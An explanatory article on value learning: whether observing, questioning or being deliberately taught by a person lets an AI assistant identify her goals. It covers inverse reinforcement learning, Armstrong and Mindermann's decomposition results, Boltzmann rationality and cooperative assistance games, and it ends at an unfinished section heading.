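# Whether questions and teaching make a person's goals identifiable to an AI

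## Why can behavior alone fail to show what a person wants?

An AI system that works for a person needs some account of what she wants. People can rarely write down everything they want, so researchers have looked for ways to infer it from what people do. In machine learning, this problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a stated objective and searches for behavior that scores well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, when econometricians had already spent more than a decade on a closely related one, dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. In one application, researchers fitted a model to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, safety and scenery. The model's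 recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Every method that infers a person's goals from her behavior assumes something about how people turn what they want into what they do, so its answer may come partly from that assumption. Watching a person leaves more uncertainty about her goals than one might expect. In some newer designs, the person deliberately teaches the AI and the AI asks her questions. Whether this resolves the uncertainty depends on what watching her left unclear.

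### Goals, planners and identifiability

The principal is the person whose goals the AI should serve. The assistant is the AI or robot that helps her without knowing her goal. A reward function represents her goals by assigning a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for what she wants more. A policy is a full description of what an agent does in every situation, including situations that never come up. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) connects reward functions to policies with a planner, a map that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner represents everything about how a person's goals lead to her actions, including her foresight, biases and slips. When a planner p maps a reward function R to a policy π, so that p(R) = π, the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of π.

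Suppose a principal eats a pastry for breakfast on 88 mornings out of 100 and fruit on the other 12. She may like pastry better and usually choose what she likes, or she may prefer fruit but often give in to the smell of butter. Both explanations fit the same breakfasts, but the right shopping list depends on which one is true.

An assistant that reasons in a Bayesian way begins with a prior probability for each reward function it considers possible. It works out how probable the observed behavior would be if that reward function were the principal's, and multiplies the two:

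P(R | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R) × P(R)

The factor P(behavior | R) comes from the assistant's response model, which is its assumption about how likely each action or answer is given the principal's goal. If two reward functions make the behavior equally probable, their relative odds remain the same as in the prior, however long the assistant watches.

The usual response model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. The model is still standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons between outputs. Developers there usually treat β as one fixed number, according to *Mitigating Cognitive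 Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

The definition of identifiability used here is close to the one in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). Let f(R) be the data that the response model predicts when the principal's goal is R. With unlimited observation, f(R) is the whole probability distribution over what she might do. Her goal R is identifiable if every reward function R′ that the assistant considers possible, and for which f(R′) = f(R), differs from R only by a harmless rescaling. Because this definition assumes unlimited data, watching for longer cannot make an unidentifiable goal identifiable. Identifiability also depends on f, so the same goal may be identifiable under one response model and not under another. Skalse and colleagues add that if the same action is best under all the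 reward functions consistent with the data, the assistant can act well without knowing which of them is true.

### Three sources of ambiguity

Some ambiguity is only a matter of units. This is the harmless rescaling in the definition above, which *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls representational. The paper counts two reward functions as equivalent when the same policies are optimal for both in every possible environment. It proves that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, always gives an equivalent reward function. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states express the same incentives as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which is the result of subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3.

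Every policy is optimal for a person who is indifferent to everything, so no observation can rule out that a person is indifferent. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the person cares about something, which is a mild assumption but does not come from the data.

Experimental ambiguity arises because the observer has seen too few situations. In Amin and Singh's illustration, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, somewhat less and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. In that maze, both reward functions produce the same path. Moving the walls reveals that the agent prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four.

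Rawat and Rust's survey describes a subtler version. A second reward function can be built from the true one by crediting the person in advance for the state each action usually leads to, then debiting her by a matching amount when she leaves that state. As long as actions keep leading where they used to, the credits and debits cancel, and both reward functions predict the same behavior. If the actions start leading elsewhere, the credits and debits no longer cancel, and the two functions predict different behavior. This matters to economists because they often want to predict what people will do under untried rules, such as a new tax on cars. Still, observing the person in other, well-chosen situations can in principle resolve experimental ambiguity.

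Moving the walls of the maze can help show what a person wants if the observer knows her planner, the process that turns her reward function into actions. Observers usually assume that she acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that appears when the observer doesn't know how rational she is. Moving the walls may not help then, because whatever she does in the new maze, some planner would produce that behavior from the reward function the observer started with.

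### Any reward function fits any policy

To isolate the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the assistant knows the principal's policy perfectly. It can predict what she will do in every situation, so further watching would add nothing. (Their policies are deterministic, though they note that the setting can imitate random ones.) The assistant still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

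Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for any reward function it receives. The policy alone therefore excludes no reward function. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the policy given a reward function is a sum over planners, P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), which can't be calculated without the probabilities P(p). They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

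Suppose the assistant must nevertheless act for her. Its regret under a reward function R is the reward it forgoes: the most that any course of action could have earned according to R, minus what its own course a earns, written V(R, a). Reversing every sign in R reverses every total, so V(−R, a) = −V(R, a). Now add the regret of a under R to its regret under −R:

[max V(R) − V(R, a)] + [V(R, a) − min V(R)] = max V(R) − min V(R)

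The right-hand side is the largest regret possible under R, and it doesn't depend on the assistant's choice. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half that amount or more. The principal's behavior is compatible with both R and −R, so the assistant cannot use it to determine which regret it faces. For the reward function with the widest spread, this means every course of action carries a possible regret of at least half the worst case. In the breakfast example, an assistant that fills half the shelf with pastry and half with fruit limits its regret to exactly half the worst case, and no assistant can guarantee less.

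Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had already proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, for a problem that looks different: an agent whose reward signal may be faulty in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann applied it to inferring what a person wants from behavior. In a report published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), a reviewer of an earlier draft saw little new in that step and thought the result on simplicity was the important contribution. Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction calls the potential regret near-maximal, but the theorem gives only half the maximum. The bound is also a worst case over all reward functions, including many that no human has ever had, so it does not predict how badly an assistant with a sensible prior would do.

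### Why simplicity does not settle it

A planner that returns the same policy whatever the person wants looks contrived, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. This usually works. Results of the "no free lunch" type, which show that no method succeeds when all hypotheses are equally open, tend to lose their force once simple hypotheses start with higher probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then exhibit three decompositions that fit any policy π and are absurd as accounts of a person:

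- The planner is indifferent and returns π regardless, and the reward function is zero everywhere. She wants nothing and simply behaves as she does.
- The planner is greedy, always taking the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever π prescribes and 0 to everything else. Whatever she does is exactly what she wanted.
- The planner is anti-greedy, always taking the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the previous one with its sign reversed. Whatever she does is what she wanted least.

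Economists know of a construction similar to the greedy pair. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. That reward function reproduces the person's observed behavior perfectly, but it is generally not the person's actual reward function.

The absurd pairs are also short to write down. Running p on R produces the policy π for any decomposition (p, R), including the true one, so a program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest decomposition. Turning the policy into an absurd pair takes only a few more lines, either for a wrapper that ignores its input or for a loop that finds a maximum. Each of the three pairs is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest decomposition, and a preference for simplicity cannot do much to exclude them.

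The sign flip is more worrying because it starts from the true account. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If (p, R) is the true account of the principal, (−p, −R) fits her behavior equally well and is only two minus signs longer. It preserves the relative importance of her concerns but reverses the sign of each one, so an assistant that adopted it would work hard to bring about what she most wants to avoid. A simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit of program, so even two minus signs could slightly favor the true account. But a program can be written to minimize as easily as to maximize, so the shorter description may not have the right sign.

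All this depends on the language the programs are written in. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true decomposition and everything else takes pages. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results for a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the operations that build the absurd and sign-flipped pairs add at most a small number c to the length. They leave the question of how small c must be to intuition. The results depend on this condition, though it seems mild because ordinary programming languages have minus signs and loops.

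They also consider ways to fix this problem. Counting running time as well as program length does not solve it, though they only sketch the proof. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because each absurd pair has one trivial half. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs as they stand. But one can still treat the person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest, which divides the complexity between planner and reward function in whatever proportion is required.

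The results so far have proofs or sketches of proofs, but Armstrong and Mindermann offer only a conjecture, argued informally, that the decomposition a sensible human judge would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible decomposition has to specify how large each bias is and where it operates. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include the size of the effect for each good. Judgments of what is rational also differ between cultures, and within one person from one occasion to the next, so a decomposition contains information about the judge that is not in the behavior. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method for finding such a decomposition, without success.

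These arguments show that a sensible decomposition is complicated, but they give less reason to think it is more complicated than the shortest program for the person's behavior, which must also be enormous. Perhaps the shortest program that generates her behavior includes something like her actual wants and reasoning. The same pattern of argument would seem to prove that nobody can find the laws of physics by looking for simple ones, since one can always split the history of the universe into an empty starting state and a "law" that lists every event. The NeurIPS reviewer who praised the simplicity result also complained that the draft assumed the extra complexity without justifying it, though the authors' reply persuaded the reviewer. If the conjecture is false, the true decomposition is among the simplest, along with the absurd ones. That would be an improvement, but simplicity still could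 not identify what she wants, because the absurd pairs and the sign-flipped pair would be within a few lines of the true one in length.

An observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a person's goal and what counts as her error. Behavior alone cannot settle this. People evidently have such assumptions, because they judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. On this argument, they could not do so using only observation and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest that evidence from inside the decision process might distinguish cases that outward behavior does not.

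### The same problem in one equation

The Boltzmann model is much narrower than the set of all planners, and it might seem to escape. For a choice between two options it gives

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

where rA and rB are the rewards of the options. Let A be the pastry and B the fruit. A frequency of 88 in 100 corresponds to β(rA − rB) ≈ 2, and that product is all that the breakfasts reveal.

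| β | rA (pastry) | rB (fruit) | β(rA − rB) | P(pastry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The top two rows show that β is confounded with the scale of the rewards. For any positive number c, the pair (β/c, cr) predicts exactly the same choices as (β, r). Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe this problem in competitive games, where a very rational player with little at stake looks just like an erratic player with a lot at stake. They remove the confound by fixing the overall size of the rewards by convention. Even if the convention is wrong, their method still recovers the relative importance of the things a player cares about. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that, in preference data, comparisons identify rewards up to an added constant when the noise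 is held fixed, but don't identify their scale when the noise must also be learned.

This is another case of rescaling, so it does no harm when the assistant is choosing among the principal's own options. It matters when the assistant has to weigh the strength of her wish against something else, such as another person's wish or the nuisance of interrupting her.

Differences in β between choices also matter. Suppose the principal picks pastry over fruit 88 percent of the time, and fruit over porridge equally often. If β is the same for both questions, the two differences in reward are equal. If she attends twice as closely to the first question, doubling its β, the first difference is only half the second. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives each comparison its own attention multiplier and a default, which is a pull toward one answer unrelated to reward. Any reward function can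 then reproduce any set of choice frequencies. For example, she might value fruit at 3 and pastry at 0, with β = 1 and a default pull of 5 toward pastry. The net pull toward pastry is 5 − 3 = 2, so she still picks it 88 percent of the time. More data of the same kind would fit this explanation and a real preference for pastry equally well. If defaults are forbidden and the multipliers are positive, her choices again show which option she prefers in each pair, but not the sizes of the differences.

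Skalse and colleagues show that what an assistant can learn from comparisons depends on the assumed noise. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while comparisons with Boltzmann errors also reveal how far apart they are. This is because the Boltzmann model ties the frequency of errors to the size of the difference, so an assistant that trusts the model can infer strength of preference from the error rate. They prove that, for a given β, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to a few specified transformations, including the credits and debits described earlier. They also note that human demonstrations are rarely exactly Boltzmann-rational.

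The bottom row of the table shows the sign flip. Replacing (β, r) with (−β, −r) does not change their product, so every predicted choice stays the same. A person with negative β chooses the worse option more often than the better one. The Boltzmann planner with parameter −β makes the same choices under r as the planner with parameter β makes under −r, so this is an instance of (−p, −R). Researchers exclude negative β by definition. Skalse and colleagues require β to be greater than zero, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) requires it to be at least zero.

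Few people would dispute the assumption behind a positive β, that people choose what they want more often than what they don't. But no record of choices could establish it, because every record fits a positive or a negative β equally well. A positive β is therefore a normative assumption, and it can mislead. A smoker who wants to quit, or a person who would rather have had the fruit, reliably chooses the worse option in one area of life while behaving sensibly elsewhere. An assistant that applies one positive β to everything will treat the lapse as a desire and stock the kitchen with food the person would rather not eat.

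Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is usually explained with a machine that only watches a person and infers what she wants from her behavior. An assistant that shares a kitchen with her can also ask whether she wants the pastry, and she can teach it by deliberately choosing the fruit while it watches. Formally, her answer is also behavior, so the theorem may cover it too. Do questions and teaching then affect whether the assistant can identify her goals?

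## How does a person who is trying to teach reveal more?

When a person knows that an assistant is learning from her, she can choose her actions partly to teach it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves this out because it treats her as acting alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model in which the person and the assistant both act, and each takes the other into account. Later authors also call this model an assistance game.

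### The assistance game

The players are the principal and the assistant, and the game has these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the principal (the human) and to the assistant (the robot).
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the set of goals the principal might have. Her actual goal is θ.
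- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players and depends on her goal.
- P₀(s, θ), a prior probability for each starting state and goal, which both players know.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts by drawing the starting state and the goal, θ, at random from P₀. Only the principal sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other chose. Because they share one reward, the principal gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, although neither is written into the rules. The shared reward also makes it clear whose goal the assistant is serving. A robot that watches someone every morning may conclude that she wants coffee, but it should not adopt drinking coffee as its own goal. In an assistance game, its objective from the start is for her to get what she wants.

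A literal human pursues her goal as though nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to prove that this can be a mistake. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the assistant initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the assistant then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

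Suppose θ = 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly better. A literal human makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. An assistant that expects a literal human can tell only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the assistant would have made 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the assistant's.

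In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A literal human does so only when θ is exactly 0.5, which almost never happens. Teaching therefore gives the principal three useful signals instead of two. The assistant still learns only which part of the range θ is in, not its exact value, but that is about all it needs to choose among its three options.

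They also simulated a larger case, in which a principal first steers a robot around a grid and the robot then drives alone. A literal demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that square was. An instructive demonstrator visited both of the good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the instructive demonstrations led to lower regret, even though the robot assumed in both cases that its demonstrator was literal. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the demonstrator to be moderately rational. A robot that expected random driving learned nothing, and if it expected perfect driving, many reward functions predicted the same route, so the demonstrator couldn't show which one was hers.

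### Agreeing on a code beforehand

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies is easier in an assistance game than in most problems where two players have different information and must anticipate each other, because the principal has only one secret, her goal θ. A hypothetical coordinator could instruct both players before the principal learns θ. It would give the assistant an action. Since the principal's action depends on θ, it would give her a rule instead, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". When she acts, the coordinator would use the rule to infer her likely goal.

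The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state and keeps a probability distribution, called a belief, over the hidden part. Here the hidden part is θ, and the number of states is the number of world states times the number of goals. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which both players need only the current state and the assistant's belief about θ.

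The coordinator's rule works as a code. Both players know it, so the assistant can read the principal's action as a message. Much of what she reveals in the optimal solution depends on this code, and she could not reveal it to an assistant that had never learned the code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' solution is the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly in advance, but they say that programming a person with her half of it is infeasible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) replaces the prior agreement with repeated play, though the person must still follow an algorithm. The principal and the assistant each run a separate learning algorithm, and the paper compares their total reward with that of the best joint policy in hindsight.

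### How teachers and learners anticipate each other

People do manage to teach one another without agreeing on a code. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, offered a model of how. A teacher picks an example d to convey a hypothesis h, and the learner knows that a teacher picked it:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

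In the first equation, the teacher favors examples that would lead the learner to believe h, and α sets how strongly. The second equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choices as the response model. Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random among the true examples, then apply the two equations in turn until the numbers stop changing. The result is a fixed point, where the teacher's choices and the learner's conclusions are each right given the other.

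Suppose a cook wants to make either soup or salad, with equal prior probability, and shows which by picking up one ingredient. Tomatoes go into both dishes, but spinach goes only into the salad. If she picks at random among suitable ingredients, she always takes tomatoes for soup and takes them half the time for salad, so a learner who sees tomatoes gives soup a probability of 2/3. If she is teaching and anticipates this inference, with α = 1, she takes tomatoes for salad only a quarter of the time, since spinach is clearer. A learner who expects her to teach this way gives soup a probability of 4/5 on seeing tomatoes. Repeating this reasoning gives 6/7, 8/9 and so on toward 1, because a cook who wants salad becomes ever more likely to pick spinach.

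*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this procedure is equivalent to alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table that records which examples are consistent with which hypotheses. Teacher and learner must share this table and their priors. Small differences between their tables or priors change the solution only slightly, but this result is about limits and does not establish how large a difference teacher and learner can tolerate.

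Shafto and colleagues tested their model in three experiments, with α fixed at 1. In the first, 73 students played a game with a rectangle hidden on a board. The teachers could see the rectangle and marked points inside or outside it for an imagined learner. The model predicts that teachers will mark inside points at opposite corners and outside points just beyond the edges. After an adjustment for area, 87 percent of the inside points were in the corners, and 97 percent of the outside points were in the nearest of three surrounding bands. Students tended to draw rectangles with two inside points at the corners when they believed a teacher had chosen the points, but not when they had chosen the points themselves.

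In the second experiment, 28 people looked at 27 cards showing lines of different lengths and chose three to teach someone the distribution of lengths. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts, whereas random draws would usually give three medium ones. Another 84 people saw three cards and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. They accepted a narrower range of lengths if they were told that a teacher had chosen the cards. In the third experiment, 86 students worked with three variables that could switch one another on. The students who taught chose which variables to switch on to show a learner the causal links, and their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97.

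The learning results were less consistent than the teaching results. In the rectangle and causal experiments, learners who had already taken a turn as teacher showed every effect the model predicted. Learners who had not taught showed two of three effects in one experiment and two of four in the other. People may therefore need practice to interpret a teacher's choices as the model describes. The experiments also gave participants much of the knowledge that a teacher and learner must have in common. Shafto and colleagues designed them so that all the hypotheses would start out equally plausible, and participants saw what kind of rectangle, line or causal structure to expect.

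### A principal who wants help

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to the assistance game but changes the teacher's aim. The teacher in the psychological model wants the learner to believe the truth, whereas the principal in an assistance game wants a result, such as dinner, and informs the assistant only as much as will help her get it.

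Let b be the assistant's belief about her goal. Let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward the team can expect if the principal now does a_H and the assistant does a_R. Her policy is the Boltzmann model applied to this quantity:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Q includes the help she will get later. An action that moves the meal forward but misleads the assistant can therefore have a lower Q than one that achieves nothing except to inform it. The assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using her policy as its response model:

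b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

It then chooses the action with the highest Q on average, weighting each goal by its belief and each of her possible responses by its probability. Finally, Q has to agree with what happens next:

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × E[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)]

The primes mark the next step, and E is an average over what may happen in it. These equations are circular, like those for teacher and learner, because Q depends on the assistant's next belief, which depends on the principal's policy, which depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve them from the end of the task backward, finding a fixed point at each step. A step may have more than one fixed point, in which case the same action can have different meanings.

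The principal in these equations is pedagogic, because she considers what her actions will teach. The assistant is pragmatic, because it assumes she does this when it interprets her actions. A literal assistant would instead assume that she acts as if it already knew her goal. The equations also require the principal to know the assistant's belief, which she cannot see. Fisac and colleagues assume that she estimates it from the assistant's actions, and they count her errors as part of the noise that β describes.

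The test setting, ChefWorld, is a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the assistant can purée and toast. In one example, the principal wants soup, but the assistant initially believes she wants salad. When she waits on her second turn, a pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and infers that she wants soup. A literal assistant that sees the same actions does not infer the right recipe.

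With four recipes and an assistant that at first thinks them equally likely, the simulated pairs cooked the right meal with these probabilities:

| Principal's β | Literal human and literal assistant | Pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

At β = 5, teaching more than doubles the success rate, but at β = 1 it hardly helps, because a teacher's signals are useful only if she sends them reliably. The reward is 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise, so at β = 1 the simulated person is only about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action that guarantees success as one that guarantees failure. At β = 5, the ratio is about 148. The table does not separate the benefit of a person who teaches from the benefit of an assistant that expects teaching, because in each pair the simulated person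 follows the policy that the assistant assumes.

### Waiting as a signal

Solving even small games this way took a lot of computing, because the coordinator in the original reduction has to consider every possible rule from goals to actions. If each player has four actions and there are four goals, the principal has 4⁴ = 256 possible rules, which makes 1,024 combinations with the assistant's actions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that most of this work is unnecessary. Because the principal knows her own goal, one can calculate her best action directly once the assistant has a plan for responding to each thing she might do. The search then has to cover only the assistant's four actions. In a game with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to about a tenth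 of a second. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory.

In this method, the principal no longer has to be perfectly rational, or even Boltzmann-rational. Her policy can be any function of her Q-values, so it can include many kinds of error, but the designer has to know that function.

Malik and colleagues solved a cooking game in which a person can signal their goal by doing nothing. The person wants either a sandwich, made from one portion of meat and two of bread, or a soup, made from one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The assistant starts with meat, which both recipes need. A literal person who wants the sandwich might add bread next, but so might one who wants soup, so the assistant remains unsure. In the optimal solution, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Someone cooking alone would have no reason to wait, but with a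 pragmatic assistant, waiting is a clearer signal than adding bread, because the assistant expects anyone who wants soup to add tomatoes. In their games with three ingredients, pairs who followed the optimal solution always made the right dish, while literal pairs failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues also matched assistants with principals they were not designed for, in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. There were four kinds of assistant, each expecting either a pedagogic or a literal human who was either perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational. The success rates, averaged over the four, were:

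| Principal's actual behavior | Average success |
|---|---|
| Pedagogic, perfectly rational | 0.94 |
| Pedagogic, Boltzmann-rational | 0.91 |
| Literal, perfectly rational | 0.70 |
| Literal, Boltzmann-rational | 0.41 |

The assistant that expected a literal, perfectly rational human made no mistakes when the person it was helping was a perfectly rational teacher. In this kitchen, whether the person taught mattered more than whether the assistant expected her to.

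A pilot study, which Malik and colleagues call very preliminary, looked at whether real people teach in this way. Twelve people each cooked with two virtual robots, after being told that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not. The student robot did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08), but clearly better in the hardest games, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they behaved much the same way with both robots, and one said she picked ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests that people may teach unprompted, but the group was small and 10 of the 12 had a technical background.

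### The ceiling on a literal assistant

The assistants in Malik and colleagues' games began with no belief about the recipe. An assistant that has known someone for a while may begin with a strong but wrong belief about their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a literal assistant can then be impossible to correct, while a pragmatic one can learn the goal from a single action.

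In their example, the two players build a shape out of four blocks. The principal places the first block, which reveals nothing about her goal, and the assistant places the second on top of it. The principal then places the third block and the assistant places the fourth. She wants either an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a squat shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side. Each correct block adds 1 to the team's score and each wrong block subtracts 1.

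Let b be the assistant's prior belief in the squat shape, and suppose she puts her block at the side. A literal assistant that takes her to be almost perfectly rational reasons as follows. Someone who wants the squat shape has to play at the side. Someone who wants the L can start at the side or on top with equal success, so she plays at the side half the time. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in the squat shape is

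b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this the inference ceiling. As the assumed β increases, the belief levels off at this value because placing the block at the side is still an optimal move for someone who wants the L. In the general two-goal case, if k actions are optimal for the true goal, m are optimal for the other, and the observed action is optimal for both, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), which is always below 1.

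The assistant builds whichever shape it thinks more likely, so the principal needs to raise its belief in the squat shape above 1/2. The ceiling exceeds 1/2 only if b exceeds 1/3. Below that, no move works. If she plays at the side, the assistant still thinks the L more likely and puts its block on top, which completes an L. If she plays on top, the assistant becomes certain that she wants the L and puts its block at the side, which also completes an L. This remains true if she is more rational, or if the assistant assumes that she is.

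With a prior of 0.2, the assistant's probability that she wants the squat shape can rise to at most 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. At 1/3, placing a second block at the side earns the team 2 if she wants the squat shape and 0 if she wants the L, for an average of 2/3. Placing it on top earns 0 if she wants the squat shape and 2 if she wants the L, for an average of 4/3. The assistant therefore places the block on top, and she gets the wrong shape.

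### How one block can settle the matter

The pragmatic assistant reasons about a pedagogic human, who in turn anticipates how a literal assistant would respond to her. That imagined literal assistant is slightly noisy, and its noise has its own rationality parameter, β_R. Take β_R = 1 and the same prior of 0.2. After a block at the side, the imagined assistant also plays at the side with probability 0.34. After a block on top, it is certain of the L but still plays on top by mistake with probability 0.12. From these figures, the pedagogic human can calculate the team reward she should expect from each move:

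| Her goal | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Squat shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L is no longer indifferent between the two moves. Starting on top is better for her because it removes the assistant's doubt. If she is perfectly rational, she always starts there, so only someone who wants the squat shape ever plays at the side. The pragmatic assistant uses these probabilities, 1 and 0, in place of the literal assistant's 1 and 1/2:

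(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0) = 1

The assistant plays at the side, and she gets the shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that an action has pedagogic leverage when it is best for the pedagogic human under only one goal. In this game, the block at the side has leverage toward the squat shape for every prior strictly between 0 and 1, so it can correct even an assistant that is 99 percent sure she wants the L.

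The literal response model predicts a block at the side under both goals, but the pedagogic model predicts it under only one, so the assistant can identify the goal from that block only if it uses the pedagogic model. Its certainty then comes entirely from the assumption that someone who wanted the L would never have begun at the side.

The principal also has to be very reliable. If she is only Boltzmann-rational, the same formulas give the pragmatic assistant these beliefs after it sees a block at the side, again with a prior of 0.2 and β_R = 1:

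| Principal's β | Belief in the squat shape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| Perfectly rational | 1 |

At β = 1, the pragmatic assistant's belief in the right shape is still below 1/3, the highest the literal assistant's belief can reach. The pragmatic assistant's belief passes 1/2, and it builds the right shape, only when β is above about 2.7.

The requirement becomes far stricter if the pedagogic human imagines a more accurate literal assistant. That assistant would almost always complete the L whichever move she made, so if she wanted the L, she would have hardly any reason to prefer one move to the other. When β_R is large and the prior is below 1/3, her preference shrinks exponentially as β_R grows. With β_R = 10, she would need a β of about 550 for the belief to pass 1/2. The theorem depends on the limit of perfect rationality, in which she acts on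 even the slightest preference. A real person placing blocks probably would not notice a difference of a few thousandths of a point.

The theorem covers games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable. In these games, every goal has at least one action that has leverage toward it and still lets the team earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal all along. The block game qualifies, since the team can earn the maximum of 2 under either goal. In an action-separable game with perfectly rational players, the assistant learns the goal in one step, and the resulting policies are optimal for the whole game. The players need no further rounds of reasoning about each other. The paper's algorithm checks whether a game qualifies, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions for each player.

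Many games will not qualify, because each goal needs its own signal and so there must be at least as many distinguishable actions as goals. With two moves, a player can distinguish two shapes in one step but not three. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case in which one action is best for several goals, where the assistant would learn only part of what it needs. Their tests used simulated players.

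### What the assistant has to know already

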